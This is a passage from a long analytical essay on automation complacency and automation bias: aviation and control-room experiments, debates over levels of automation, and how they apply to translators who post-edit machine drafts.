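*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, described a simulated flight with 80 students. They tracked a target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right.

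The eight trials included 100 events. For six of the events, the aid gave no prompt when a response was needed, and for six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students without the aid faced the same events and had to find all of them themselves.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which it gave no prompt, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The correct information was on the same screen each time, and the students knew it was more reliable than the aid.

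Over the whole session, the students with the aid still did better than those without it, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events compared with 83.68. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about six on the 12 where it was wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) wrote in the abstract of the published version, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, that people in the non-automated setting outperformed those with the aid. That is true of the events where the aid failed, but not of the session as a whole.

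However, the total counts every event equally. By the 2000 model's measure of risk, the aid could still do more harm than good if it erred on the few events that mattered most.

Professional pilots also made these errors. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly a simulated "glass cockpit", in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. The pilots missed about 55% of the events that the automation failed to report. When they received a false message about an engine fire, they shut down the engine, even though its other indicators were normal.

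Many of the pilots later remembered seeing fire indications that had not been there. When accident investigators ask people what they checked, a pilot who sincerely reports having confirmed a warning may therefore be reconstructing what the evidence ought to have been.

Telling some of the pilots that they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. But Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation against other indications more often and made fewer errors. They made this comparison after the experiment, without random assignment. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so the finding does not show that an employer could produce the same behaviour by reminding people of their responsibility.

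Adding a second person did not reduce errors either. In another experiment in the NASA report, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members responsible for monitoring. On average, they made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each kind. The co-pilot also had arithmetic problems to complete, which perhaps made this a poor test of a second checker, although real colleagues have other work too.

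The same experiment compared three sets of instructions. One group was told they could verify the aid's information, and another that they must. A third was taught about automation bias, including what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. The third group averaged 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.31 for those told they must verify and 3.84 for those told they could. None of the instructions reduced omission errors, and adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages did not affect either kind of error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in the published version.

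Parasuraman and Manzey stated in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is correct if "prevent" means eliminate, since even the best group followed more than two of six wrong instructions, but the wording obscures a worthwhile reduction of about a third. The difference between the two kinds of error also makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives a person a moment to remember her training and an unannounced event does not.

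### Why trust explains so little

In the early 1990s, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire about attitudes to everyday automation such as cash machines. Parasuraman and Manzey found that the link between such self-reports and how well people actually monitor machines was weak, and that some studies found none. This suggests that complacency is not simply a matter of trusting the machine too much.

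In the NASA report, the aid correctly announced 94% of events, but the students who used it thought it announced only about 81%. They also underestimated how often its instructions were right. On average, then, the students trusted the aid less than it deserved and still relied on it too much when it was wrong.

Individual differences were only moderately related to errors. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). In Skitka's own summary, those who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in the report contradict this. Errors were most closely related to the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task, which correlated at 0.66 with commission errors and 0.44 with omission errors.

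This fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, because a person can leave a job to a machine without expecting it to do the job well. But the students answered these questions after the trials, so those who had followed the aid may have concluded from their own behaviour that they had left the job to it.

### The integrated model

Researchers had studied complacency mainly in people who watch automated processes, and automation bias mainly in people who receive advice from automated systems. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. In their model, a person's characteristics, the machine and the working situation together lead the person to miss a failure. The model is a causal diagram without equations, so it predicts the direction of an effect but not its size.

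Complacency begins with "complacency potential", a person's tendency to pay less attention to a particular machine. This tendency depends partly on the person, including her personality and attitude to technology, and partly on how reliable the machine is, how consistently it behaves and how much it does. At this stage nothing has gone wrong and there is nothing for an observer to see.

Whether the tendency affects behaviour depends on the situation. Suppose an air traffic controller has an aid that detects conflicts. On a quiet night she may check every pair of aircraft herself, even though she thinks the aid is excellent. When traffic builds up and several pilots call at once, she has to give something less attention, and she may choose the conflicts because the aid seems to be handling them well. Fatigue can have the same effect as a heavy workload.

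The result is an attentional bias, which can take two forms. The controller may look at the raw radar data less often, as those who missed the conflict in Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment did. Or she may look just as often but process what she sees less thoroughly, as people apparently did when the gauges lay over the tracking task. Either way, she knows less about the traffic than she would if she were detecting conflicts herself.

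If the aid is right, the controller has saved some effort and no error results. If it fails to announce a conflict, she may make an omission error, and if it gives a wrong recommendation, she may make a commission error. The same loss of attention leads to both errors, which is why Parasuraman and Manzey thought complacency and automation bias should share an explanation.

The outcome then affects complacency potential. Each time the controller checks less and nothing bad happens, she has a little more reason to believe that checking less is safe, which encourages her to check even less. Parasuraman and Manzey compared this to learned carelessness, in which people who take a risk without suffering for it gradually stop noticing the risk. If she notices a failure, her trust falls and she becomes more attentive, at least for a time.

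The loop is stronger than the machine's reliability alone would make it, because a person can learn only from the errors she finds out about, and she finds fewer when she checks less. If an aid is right 199 times out of 200, a controller who never checks it will see nothing go wrong at least 199 times, and all 200 times if the one error does no immediate harm or someone else deals with it later. The same was true in the 1993 experiment, where missed malfunctions were silently corrected.

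This account explains several results that would otherwise seem unrelated. Variable reliability and periods of manual control interrupt the run of uneventful experience, while practice with a machine that works prolongs it. Questionnaires about trust predict behaviour poorly because they measure at most a person's tendency to become complacent, and whether that tendency affects what she does depends on her workload and recent experience.

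The model's breadth is also a weakness. If a controller misses a failure after looking away, the model's explanation is reduced attention, and if she misses it while looking straight at it, the explanation is less thorough processing. Eye trackers can test the first explanation independently because they record where people look. Researchers have no equally direct measure of how thoroughly someone processes what she sees, and they often infer it from the miss they want to explain.

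### People who check language models

The classic experiments used gauges, radar displays and short instructions. A language model instead produces text that often includes reasons, and the person checking it has to judge whether the text is true. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether people still follow wrong advice when a language model writes it.

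The researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, and gave each of them six written medical cases. One group could consult unaltered recommendations from GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The doctors could reject any of the recommendations.

Doctors who received the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Neither their general training in AI nor their medical knowledge fully protected the doctors. Their errors resemble the commission errors of the pilots and students, except that the doctors were misled by a plausible paragraph rather than a false warning.

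The trial shows that doctors do worse with wrong advice than with right advice. Because it had no group working without a language model, it can't show how much worse they do with wrong advice than they would alone. Skitka's experiment made that comparison for omissions. The researchers also inserted errors into half the cases, far more than a doctor would expect from a system in daily use. If the loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model is right, rarer errors would be harder to catch.

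Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested a much larger group of 2,784 people in *Bias in the Loop* (2025). Participants reviewed an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task, and some had to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong. This group engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. Participants who were sceptical about AI found errors more reliably than those who were favourable to it, a stronger effect of attitudes than the aviation studies had found.

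The gauge experiments could not show the effect of required corrections, because pressing a key to report a displaced pointer took almost no effort. When finding an error creates work, a person has a reason to accept the machine's answer even if she has looked at it. An observer who sees only her final answer cannot tell whether she accepted an error to avoid the work or failed to notice it.

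## Objections: rational checking, vague labels and levels that fail to predict

Most experiments on complacency compare groups of people with each other. Few compare people with a standard of how much checking would have been right, although the working definition requires one. In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how operators monitor machines, argued that without such a standard nobody can tell whether an operator who missed a failure was complacent.

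### How much checking is worth its cost

Moray and Inagaki argue that checking a reliable machine infrequently can be optimal. An operator with a dozen instruments can't look at all of them at once, so she does best to look often at those likely to need her and seldom at one that almost never goes wrong. If that instrument fails between looks, she will miss the failure even though she divided her attention as well as anyone could.

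The same reasoning applies to someone who checks separate items, such as invoices or sentences. A check is worth making if

error probability × chance of catching the error × loss if it gets through > cost of the check.

Suppose that an error that gets through takes 100 minutes to fix, and that a check takes half a minute and catches 80% of errors. If the machine gets 1% of items wrong, each check saves 0.01 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.8 minutes on average, which is more than the half-minute it takes. If the machine gets 0.5% wrong, a check saves only 0.4 minutes on average and isn't worth making. The break-even point is an error rate of 0.625%, or one item in 160.

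At the lower rate, 1,000 items contain five errors. Checking every item takes 500 minutes and misses one error, which adds 100 minutes, for a total of 600. Checking nothing misses all five errors, for a total of 500 minutes. An experimenter might rank the person who checks nothing as the most complacent participant, because her detection rate is zero, but she has chosen the policy with the lower total.

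The answer depends heavily on the figures. If the harm from an error is set at 1,000 minutes instead of 100, checking is worthwhile down to an error rate of one in 1,600. The calculation also combines time and harm that may fall on different people. The translator of the drug leaflet spends the half-minute and the patient suffers the harm, so a translator who considers only the consequences for herself will check less than the patient would want.

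An average error rate can mislead, too. Suppose that four of the five errors fall among 100 items that the checker can recognise as difficult. If she checks only those 100, a tenth of the items, she spends 50 minutes and misses about two errors. Including the time lost to those errors, the total is about 230 minutes, less than half the total if she checks nothing.

Design affects whether checking is worthwhile because it affects how long a check takes. If a better screen cut the check from 30 seconds to five, checking would be worthwhile at error rates as low as about one in 960. Moray and Inagaki objected to the word "complacent" partly for this reason. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, they wrote that the word blames the operator for behaviour that "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

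Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing standard. They worked out the best way to divide attention among several tasks in a flight simulation, one of them automated, and assigned a penalty to departures from it. When they applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation incurred higher penalties for their monitoring. This supports the complacency account, but these participants' monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should make it less efficient.

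The best strategy in this model was also the same however reliable the automation was. The rule that a more reliable machine should be checked less therefore does not hold for every task.

Parasuraman and Manzey accepted much of the criticism and included a standard of monitoring in their definition. They also pointed to better evidence than detection rates. In experiments with a simulated life-support system, the researchers knew which readings a participant needed to verify a diagnosis, so they could count the ones she skipped. This shows how many checks a full verification takes, but not how many are worth making.

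Rational checking can explain much of the older evidence. When an operator has other tasks, each look at the gauges takes time away from them, so she should look less often. A sensible division of effort would also produce the pattern in Skitka's simulated flight, where the students with an aid missed more when it failed but did better overall.

Other results fit the idea of rational checking less well. The same students underestimated how reliable their aid was, which should have made them check more than necessary, and checking took only a glance. Yet on average they followed most of its wrong instructions. Some of what experimenters have called complacency is probably a sensible way to save effort, but these students were not simply acting on a correct estimate of the aid's reliability.

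### Whether the word explains anything

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a broader version of Moray and Inagaki's complaint about blame. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), they argued that complacency belongs to everyday psychology and only looks like a scientific explanation. They used it as their main example of a "folk model" and made three charges against such models.

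Dekker and Hollnagel argued in 2004 that a folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. Suppose an investigator writes that the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did not compare their two sets of positions because they were complacent. The explanation is circular if the only evidence of complacency is that they did not compare the positions.

They also charged that no observation can refute a folk model. Whether an operator counts as complacent depends on whether they missed the failure, so the idea fits any outcome. And people apply folk models to situations that the original research didn't cover.

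Railway safety is one field where the word "complacency" has been stretched. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and incidents that had involved track workers since 2005. According to Aerossurance, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor in its classification and appeared in 75% of cases. In a 2015 near miss close to Doncaster, a team had walked back from its work site with trains running and come to no harm, so it did the same after lunch. The whole team agreed that complacency had played a part, but the workers had no automated system to monitor. Using the same word for their behaviour and for the results of an experiment with gauges does not mean that the experiment explains what they did.

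Aerossurance also describes an alternative from the safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones, who proposed in 2012 that investigators ask about risk instead. Training might help a worker who doesn't notice a risk, while one who notices it and accepts it may need a different schedule or a safer route. The proposal splits a broad label into smaller ones, but noticing and accepting a risk are still states of mind that an investigator has to infer. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted human factors to rely less on such inferences and to describe what people do.

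Dekker had already attacked the 2000 model in a 2002 paper with David Woods, which likened this way of dividing work between people and machines to "abracadabra". The model's creators, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, answered both papers in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They defended the three ideas in the title with evidence from a large body of experiments. They argued that researchers can measure each idea through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, can add computer models, and can use the results to prove a hypothesis wrong. They also insisted that these ideas are distinct from performance. For example, two operators may do equally well while one is close to her limit and the other has attention to spare.

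The reply is convincing for workload, which has measures that do not depend on whether the operator made a mistake. It is less complete for complacency, which was the main example in the 2004 paper but not one of the three ideas that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out to defend. The complacency experiments offer a better answer to the charge that nothing could refute the idea, because the 1993 prediction about constant reliability could have failed, and eye tracking measures checking independently of whether the operator missed something. The criticism does hold for accident investigations, where the investigator usually has neither a comparison group nor a record of where anyone looked.

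Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, have since restated their position without discussing complacency by name. They argue that the field treats variation in how people work as a defect to be removed by training, procedures, design or automation. The job as planners picture it, "work-as-imagined", always differs from the job as people do it, "work-as-done", and people adjust to make up the difference. In one hospital study, anaesthetic teams had to go through a long set-up before each heart operation so that a new monitoring system would show what they needed. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although the designers had not planned it.

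This matters for complacency because a rule about how much to check is part of work-as-imagined. If experienced workers regularly check less than it requires, the rule may be unrealistic. Hollnagel and Dekker recommend asking workers why their approach makes sense and what gets in their way before judging them. But variation is not always helpful. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* also departed from the prescribed way of working when they left out a cross-check, and an observer cannot use the argument to identify dangerous departures beforehand.

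### The taller the tree, the harder it falls

A third dispute concerns the levels in the 2000 model. Parasuraman and colleagues expected operators who hand over more of the decision-making to be less prepared to take over when the machine fails. Researchers later combined the type and level of automation into a single measure, the degree of automation, which is higher when the machine does more of a function or takes over later-stage functions such as deciding and acting.

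In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, on what happens as the degree of automation rises. It covered eighteen studies. According to *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020), each study had to compare different degrees of automation and measure performance on the automated task. It also had to measure performance when the automation unexpectedly failed, or people's situation awareness before the failure.

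With a higher degree of automation, people performed better in routine work and had a lower workload, but they had less situation awareness and did worse when the automation failed. Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. A more highly automated surgical navigation system, for instance, should help the surgeon more when it works and harm her performance more when it makes a mistake.

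To produce the summary, the analysts ranked each study's degrees of automation and its results, treating results as different only if the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they show no relation. If a study tests three degrees and the two higher ones both beat the lowest but do not differ from each other, tau is 0.816. This method lets analysts combine studies that measured very different things, but it ignores how large the effects were and counts an effect as zero if the study was too small to detect it.

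### Professionals in complex jobs

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in realistic simulators of industrial plants, doubted that the result applied to such work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 studies had participants who were not students. One of the four, with airline pilots, found the expected benefit in routine work. Another, with military personnel working outside their own speciality, found that routine performance got worse as automation increased. Every other value the meta-analysis recorded for these four studies was zero.

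One of the studies coded as zero is Metzger and Parasuraman's, in which air traffic controllers nevertheless detected a conflict better without an aid than with an inaccurate one. Coding a study can evidently hide a result that its researchers considered important. In any case, four studies are too few to establish that professionals are immune. Jamieson and Skraaning also accepted that levels of automation might support useful predictions about simple work.

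They also reported that practitioners had tried levels of automation and given them up. Several airlines wrote policies that arranged cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy, but found that pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off in many combinations. The airlines revised the policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone had found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

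The 2000 model already addresses part of the airlines' difficulty, since it has a separate scale for each type of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning objected that refinements like this add combinations until each system needs its own description and a designer can no longer look up what to expect.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports their own experiment with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. The crews followed operating procedures either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. They first tested a system of valves that relieves pressure in the plant, and one valve stuck open. Later, another fault occurred and the reactor shut down automatically. Both times, the crew had to close off the stuck valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.

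The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with the failure. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the effect was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the effect properly. Their most serious objection was that the valve had failed rather than the computer support. The lumberjack effect concerns people who lose their support or receive wrong advice from it. If the support keeps working while something else breaks, more support may well help.

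They also questioned how the study measured situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures, and its eight crews might have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators also reported feeling more "out of the loop" as automation increased, as the lumberjack effect predicts, but Jamieson and Skraaning had given these answers little weight.

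Jamieson and Skraaning answered the point about numbers with a larger analysis, which added two scenarios from the same series of experiments and again found no effect on response time or performance. They thought the operators' impressions might reflect unfamiliarity with the new system. Neither answer addresses the measure of awareness, which remains the weakest part of the study because it supports the most surprising result. The experiment is good evidence that more automation doesn't always make professionals worse at handling a fault in the plant, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the automation misleads them.

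### What counts as a failure

The stuck valve is harder to classify than it seems. Because it had not closed, the conditions for the next step of the procedure were not met, and the computer support could not continue. An engineer might say that the computer support worked correctly throughout, but for the crew it had stopped.

In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification of automation failures, which a journal published with fifteen commentaries. An elementary failure is a simple loss of function, such as a power cut. In a systemic failure, the automation may work as designed but in conditions its designers did not plan for, or it may hide damage by compensating for a broken part. In a breakdown of interaction, the operator can't recognise what the machine is doing, for instance because it has entered a hidden mode. The autopilot of the *Royal Majesty* steered accurately by false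 positions, which seems to be both a systemic failure and a breakdown of interaction.

Laboratory studies cover only part of this range. The commentators Kanaan and Donmez classified 93 failure events from research on automated driving. Most involved a machine in an unexpected or hidden mode, and only two studies included a systemic failure. Another commentator, Shayne Loft, criticised most experiments, including his own, for distributing failures at random, so that participants can learn how often the machine fails but not when. He had seen operators in aviation and defence who knew the conditions in which their automation was unreliable and could predict when to step in. Such operators can check selectively, as the person with 100 difficult items does, so an experiment with random failures may underestimate them.

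In the same issue, Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, raised another objection to the control room study: its crews did not have to perform two tasks at once. This would matter a great deal, because complacency depends heavily on competing tasks. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the operators had to watch the whole plant and deal with several developing problems at the same time. The exchange did not settle whether the lumberjack effect holds in complex work. But none of the commentators defended the usual laboratory failures as representative of real ones, which weakens the evidence both for and against the effect.

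### High automation with high human control

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to levels for a different reason. Sheridan's ten levels run from a person who does everything to a computer that ignores her, so each gain for the machine looks like a loss for the person. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions, which gives four combinations:

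| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Playing the piano, riding a bicycle | A surgical robot that makes the surgeon's incisions more precise |
| **Low human control** | A clock, a mousetrap, a land mine | An airbag, a pacemaker |

Shneiderman recommends combining high automation with high human control for complex, poorly understood tasks whose circumstances vary, but not for every device. An airbag has to act before anyone could approve it, and people play the piano partly for the pleasure of doing it themselves. He also warns against too much automation and too much human control, since both are dangerous. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down, and its pilots did not know that it existed. Aircraft prevent pilots from engaging reverse thrust before the wheels are on the ground to guard against too much human control.

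He acknowledges that the four types of automation in the 2000 model refine the older scale, but he thinks the model still implies that full automation is the goal. That reading is unfair, because the 2000 paper set a limit at level 4 for risky decisions in air traffic control.

Shneiderman's argument applies better to the ten levels themselves, which mainly describe who has the authority to act. A surgical robot does a lot of work with almost no authority, and a single "level" number can't show both. But his framework is a guide for designers and includes no experiment on how well people use the control they have. A person with full power to reject a machine's proposal can still accept it without checking it, so a design that combines high automation with high control may still produce complacency.

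### What remains of the 2000 account

A person may have good reasons to leave a reliable machine unchecked, so the argument from rational checking undermines the 2000 paper's claim that complacency is excessive trust. The argument supports the paper's advice to consider reliability and the consequences of errors, since the checking rule includes both. A designer who expects people to catch the machine's mistakes also needs to know how long a check takes and how often it succeeds.

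The "folk model" criticism does not affect the four types of automation, because they describe what a machine does, not anyone's state of mind. It also doesn't undermine the claim that competing tasks reduce checking, because experiments can test that claim. But after an accident, the word "complacency" at best describes what happened rather than explains it, unless someone has measured the checking separately from its result.

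The dispute over levels leaves more doubt. The ten levels are still useful for describing authority, but there is little evidence outside simple laboratory tasks that they predict how professionals will cope with a failure. The procedure in the 2000 paper doesn't need a general law of this kind because it relies on research into the particular system, which for translation software means research on translators.

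## The case for applying the model to post-editing

Parasuraman and colleagues wrote their 2000 model with air traffic control in mind. Applying it to translators means deciding what each translation tool automates and to what degree. Translation researchers have graded these tools on two scales, one from the car industry and one from the 2000 paper.

### Six levels borrowed from driving

In 1992 the machine translation researchers John Hutchins and Harold Somers described four kinds of translation: human translation without technical aids, machine-aided human translation, human-aided machine translation, and fully automatic translation. The middle two have since become hard to tell apart, because editing programs now offer old human translations and new machine drafts in the same window.

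Christensen, Bundgaard and colleagues (2022), in *What motor vehicles and translation machines have in common*, proposed a replacement adapted from the six levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses to classify self-driving cars. A translation system's level depends mainly on who translates, who finds and corrects errors, and who takes over if the system fails.

| Level | Who translates | Who looks for errors | Who takes over after a failure | Example |
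|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Translator | Translator | Translator | Translation with at most an online dictionary |
| 1 | Translator, while the system does part of the work | Translator | Translator | Translation memory, automatic term lookup |
| 2 | System | Translator | Translator | Machine translation with post-editing |
| 3 | System | System | Translator, when the system asks | A system that corrects its own drafts of certain kinds of text |
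| 4 | System | System | System | A system that needs no help with one genre in one language pair |
| 5 | System | System | System | A system that needs no help with any text |

A car at level 2 steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the driver can stop watching, for example in a motorway traffic jam, but has to take back control when the car prompts them to.

Post-editing belongs at level 2, whether it is light or full and whether the translator edits a finished draft or works interactively. The system writes the translation, and the translator has to watch for errors the whole time. No higher level requires continuous monitoring, so the concept of complacency fits level 2 better.

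Level 3 also depends on the system detecting when it needs help. The failures Christensen and colleagues considered include an engine that stops working and a text that is about to exceed what the system can handle. The "not" missing from the drug leaflet fits neither case, because the system delivered the sentence on time and detected no problem. A translator who waited for a request would never see the error. In some workflows, AI agents review one another's translations to try to catch such errors.

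Christensen and colleagues called their proposal a first step and pointed out where it fits badly. A car can take over the steering and leave the speed to the driver, but a translation system can hardly analyse a sentence without also translating it, which casts doubt on level 1. Limits on where a system can operate are also harder to picture for translation, because a car may leave the area it can handle but a text rarely changes language. The level depends on the features in use, so if a translator switches machine translation off for one sentence, the level drops for that sentence.

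They did not cite the 2000 model or mention complacency, though the point about complacency at level 2 follows from their levels.

### Translation tools on the ten-level scale

Moorkens and Guerberof Arenas apply the 2000 paper's ten levels directly to translation in *Artificial intelligence, automation and the language industry*. They put spelling and grammar checkers at level 2, and suggestions from translation memories and term databases at levels 3 and 4. A machine draft that the translator can approve or edit is at level 5, and machine translation that is released without review is at level 10.

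Moorkens, Castilho and colleagues (2024), in *Proposal for a Triple Bottom Line for Translation Automation and Sustainability*, graded post-editing slightly differently. They described it as giving the user a single option, which corresponds to level 4, and reserved approval or veto for interactive systems. Both gradings can be right, because tools differ. Some show the draft in a side panel, and the translator has to insert it. Others put it directly in the translation field, where one key press confirms it. The translator of the leaflet was using a tool of the second kind.

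In the table below, the levels for term lookup, translation memory and machine drafts come from these two works. The other levels, the division into functions and the last column, which follows the leaflet sentence, are extrapolations from the 2000 model that these researchers did not make.

| Tool | Functions the machine takes over | Level of deciding | What the translator has to do | Where she could catch the lost "not" |
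|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term lookup | Acquiring information | 3–4, for single terms | Choose the term and write the sentence | While writing |
| Translation memory match | Acquiring and analysing information, proposing a choice | 3–4 | Accept, adapt or reject an old translation | While adapting the match |
| Machine draft | Analysing, choosing and writing | 4–5 | Confirm or edit | Only by comparing the draft with the English |
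| Automatic post-editing | The same, plus a first round of correction | 7–10 for its own corrections, 5 for the finished sentence | Confirm or edit | Only by comparing the corrected draft with the English |
| Automatic approval | The same, plus accepting the result | 7–10, depending on what it reports | Nothing | Only if she inspects approved sentences |

With term lookup, the translator sees *Do not take this medicine with aspirin* and a note giving the client's preferred Spanish word for aspirin. She writes the rest herself from the English. She could still leave out the "not" by mistake, but she isn't working from a machine draft that might already omit it.

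A translation memory can supply the wrong sentence. Suppose the new text says *Do not take this medicine with aspirin*, and the memory contains *Take this medicine with aspirin*, from the leaflet for a different heart drug, with its Spanish translation. The tool offers that translation with a similarity score, and many tools also mark the words that differ between the two English sentences. The translator then sees "Do not" marked and has to add it to the Spanish. But if an earlier translator stored the correct English sentence with the wrong Spanish one, the score is 100% and the tool marks no words.

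With a machine draft, she sees the English beside *Tome este medicamento con aspirina*. The tool has no earlier sentence for comparison, so it marks no difference. She has to press a key to confirm the segment, with or without editing it first, and she can catch the error only by reading both sentences. If she misses it, a reviser might catch it, provided the client has paid for one.

In automatic post-editing, a second program corrects the draft before the translator opens it. It may restore the missing *No*, or it may miss the error and improve the style, so the wrong sentence reads even better. If the screen shows that the program made changes, the translator may conclude that something has already checked the sentence. In Skitka's simulated flight, the students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made the most errors.

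Automatic approval uses quality estimation, in which a program predicts how good a translation is without a human translation to compare it with. Moorkens and Guerberof Arenas describe workflows in which segments rated poor go to a person and those rated acceptable pass through, but they add that the estimates are imperfect. If the program gives the leaflet sentence a high score, the translator may find the segment locked or not see it at all, so she has nothing to do. Someone would have to inspect a sample of approved segments or read the whole leaflet to find the error before a patient did.

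The 2000 paper's distinction between highlighting and filtering applies to post-editing. A careful translator can still find an error in a locked segment that stays on the screen, but not in a hidden one. Whoever decided to let the program approve a hidden segment is responsible for any error in it.

Moorkens and Guerberof Arenas associate this kind of filtering with material such as online travel reviews, and they expect professionals to translate texts about medical devices. But they report that many organisations send all their translation work to post-editing to save money. According to Slator's *How Automation Affects the Translation Profession*, 45% of language companies in a 2022 survey ran more than a quarter of their projects through automated workflows. These workflows often just convert files and count words, so the figure does not show how many sentences went unchecked.

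The translator's work changes most when she moves from a translation memory to a machine draft. Tools up to and including the translation memory either leave her to write from the English or, when a match is imperfect, tend to point her to the difference. With a machine draft, she can finish the sentence without reading the English.

### Why post-editors might check too little

The case for expecting complacency among post-editors rests on five premises:

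1. The machine's drafts are usually right.
2. The serious errors that remain are rare and often leave no sign in the translation.
3. A translator can complete a segment without reading the source.
4. She can approve a draft with one key press.
5. Other work competes for the attention that a comparison would need.

In the aviation experiments, people supervising a usually reliable machine under conditions similar to those of post-editing missed failures they could have seen. If the premises hold and the conditions are similar enough, some post-editors will check too little and miss errors as a result.

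There is good reason to think that drafts in widely used languages are usually right. *QE4PE* (2025), a study of error marking in post-editing, attributes the spread of post-editing to evidence that it makes translators more productive without lowering quality, which would be hard to achieve with mostly bad drafts. Many clients also expect good drafts, since post-editors are commonly told to keep as much of the machine's wording as possible. The premise is weaker for languages with little digital text and for specialised subjects that the system was not trained on, where translators may find too many errors to trust the drafts.

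When errors are rare, even translators who check carefully seldom find one. Suppose that one draft sentence in 200 has a serious error and that the errors occur independently. About 37% of translators who checked their first 200 sentences perfectly would then find no serious errors (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If the rate were one in 1,000, about 82% would find none. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, checking repeatedly without seeing any benefit encourages people to check less.

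Besides fluent mistranslations, Moorkens and Guerberof Arenas warn of "hallucinations", output unrelated to the source. Some errors are visible in the translation alone. A Belgian study that Christensen and colleagues cite found that neural systems sometimes produce words that do not exist in the target language. Finding these might keep a translator alert, but it might also give her false confidence. She can spend all morning correcting nonexistent words and clumsy phrases by reading only the Spanish, and feel that she has checked thoroughly.

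The premise about the unread source is the best supported, because it follows from how the work is set up. Someone who translates from scratch has to read the English. A post-editor, as the translation researcher Sharon O'Brien has argued, has to analyse both the source sentence and the machine's proposal. However, a post-editor can produce a plausible text from the proposal alone. The source becomes a check, like the second set of positions on the bridge of the *Royal Majesty*, and confirming a segment does not prove that anyone has read the source.

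Approval by one keystroke is a weaker premise. Hahn and Hansman's experiment with pilots did not show that automatic loading made them miss more errors than typing did. The effort of correcting may matter more than the key press. A post-editor has to rewrite a sentence each time she finds an error, much as participants in Beck and colleagues' data-labelling experiment had to make corrections.

The tasks that compete for a post-editor's attention are mostly other checks. Under Christensen and colleagues' scheme, the person who monitors a translation also has to consider terminology, grammar, context, the client's instructions and any style guide. These can distract her from checking whether the sentence means the same as the English, much as typing may have distracted Hahn and Hansman's pilots from the route.

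Deadlines and the way companies distribute work add to the pressure. In a 2020 survey of 6,925 translators, 89% used online platforms for translation work. Some platforms score translators on punctuality and other criteria, and use the scores to decide who is offered the next job. Moorkens and colleagues argue that translators scored this way learn to deliver on time and communicate politely, and have less need to produce the best translation they can. Some streaming companies have divided films and series among several translators to get subtitles sooner, which leaves each translator with less context for spotting a sentence that cannot be right.

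However, the classic experiments varied the number of tasks, and time pressure is not the same as a second task. Those tasks were also separate, whereas a post-editor's duties concern the same sentence, so working on one may help with another. The argument therefore gives grounds for a prediction, but testing it requires counting the errors that post-editors miss.

### What a missed error can cost

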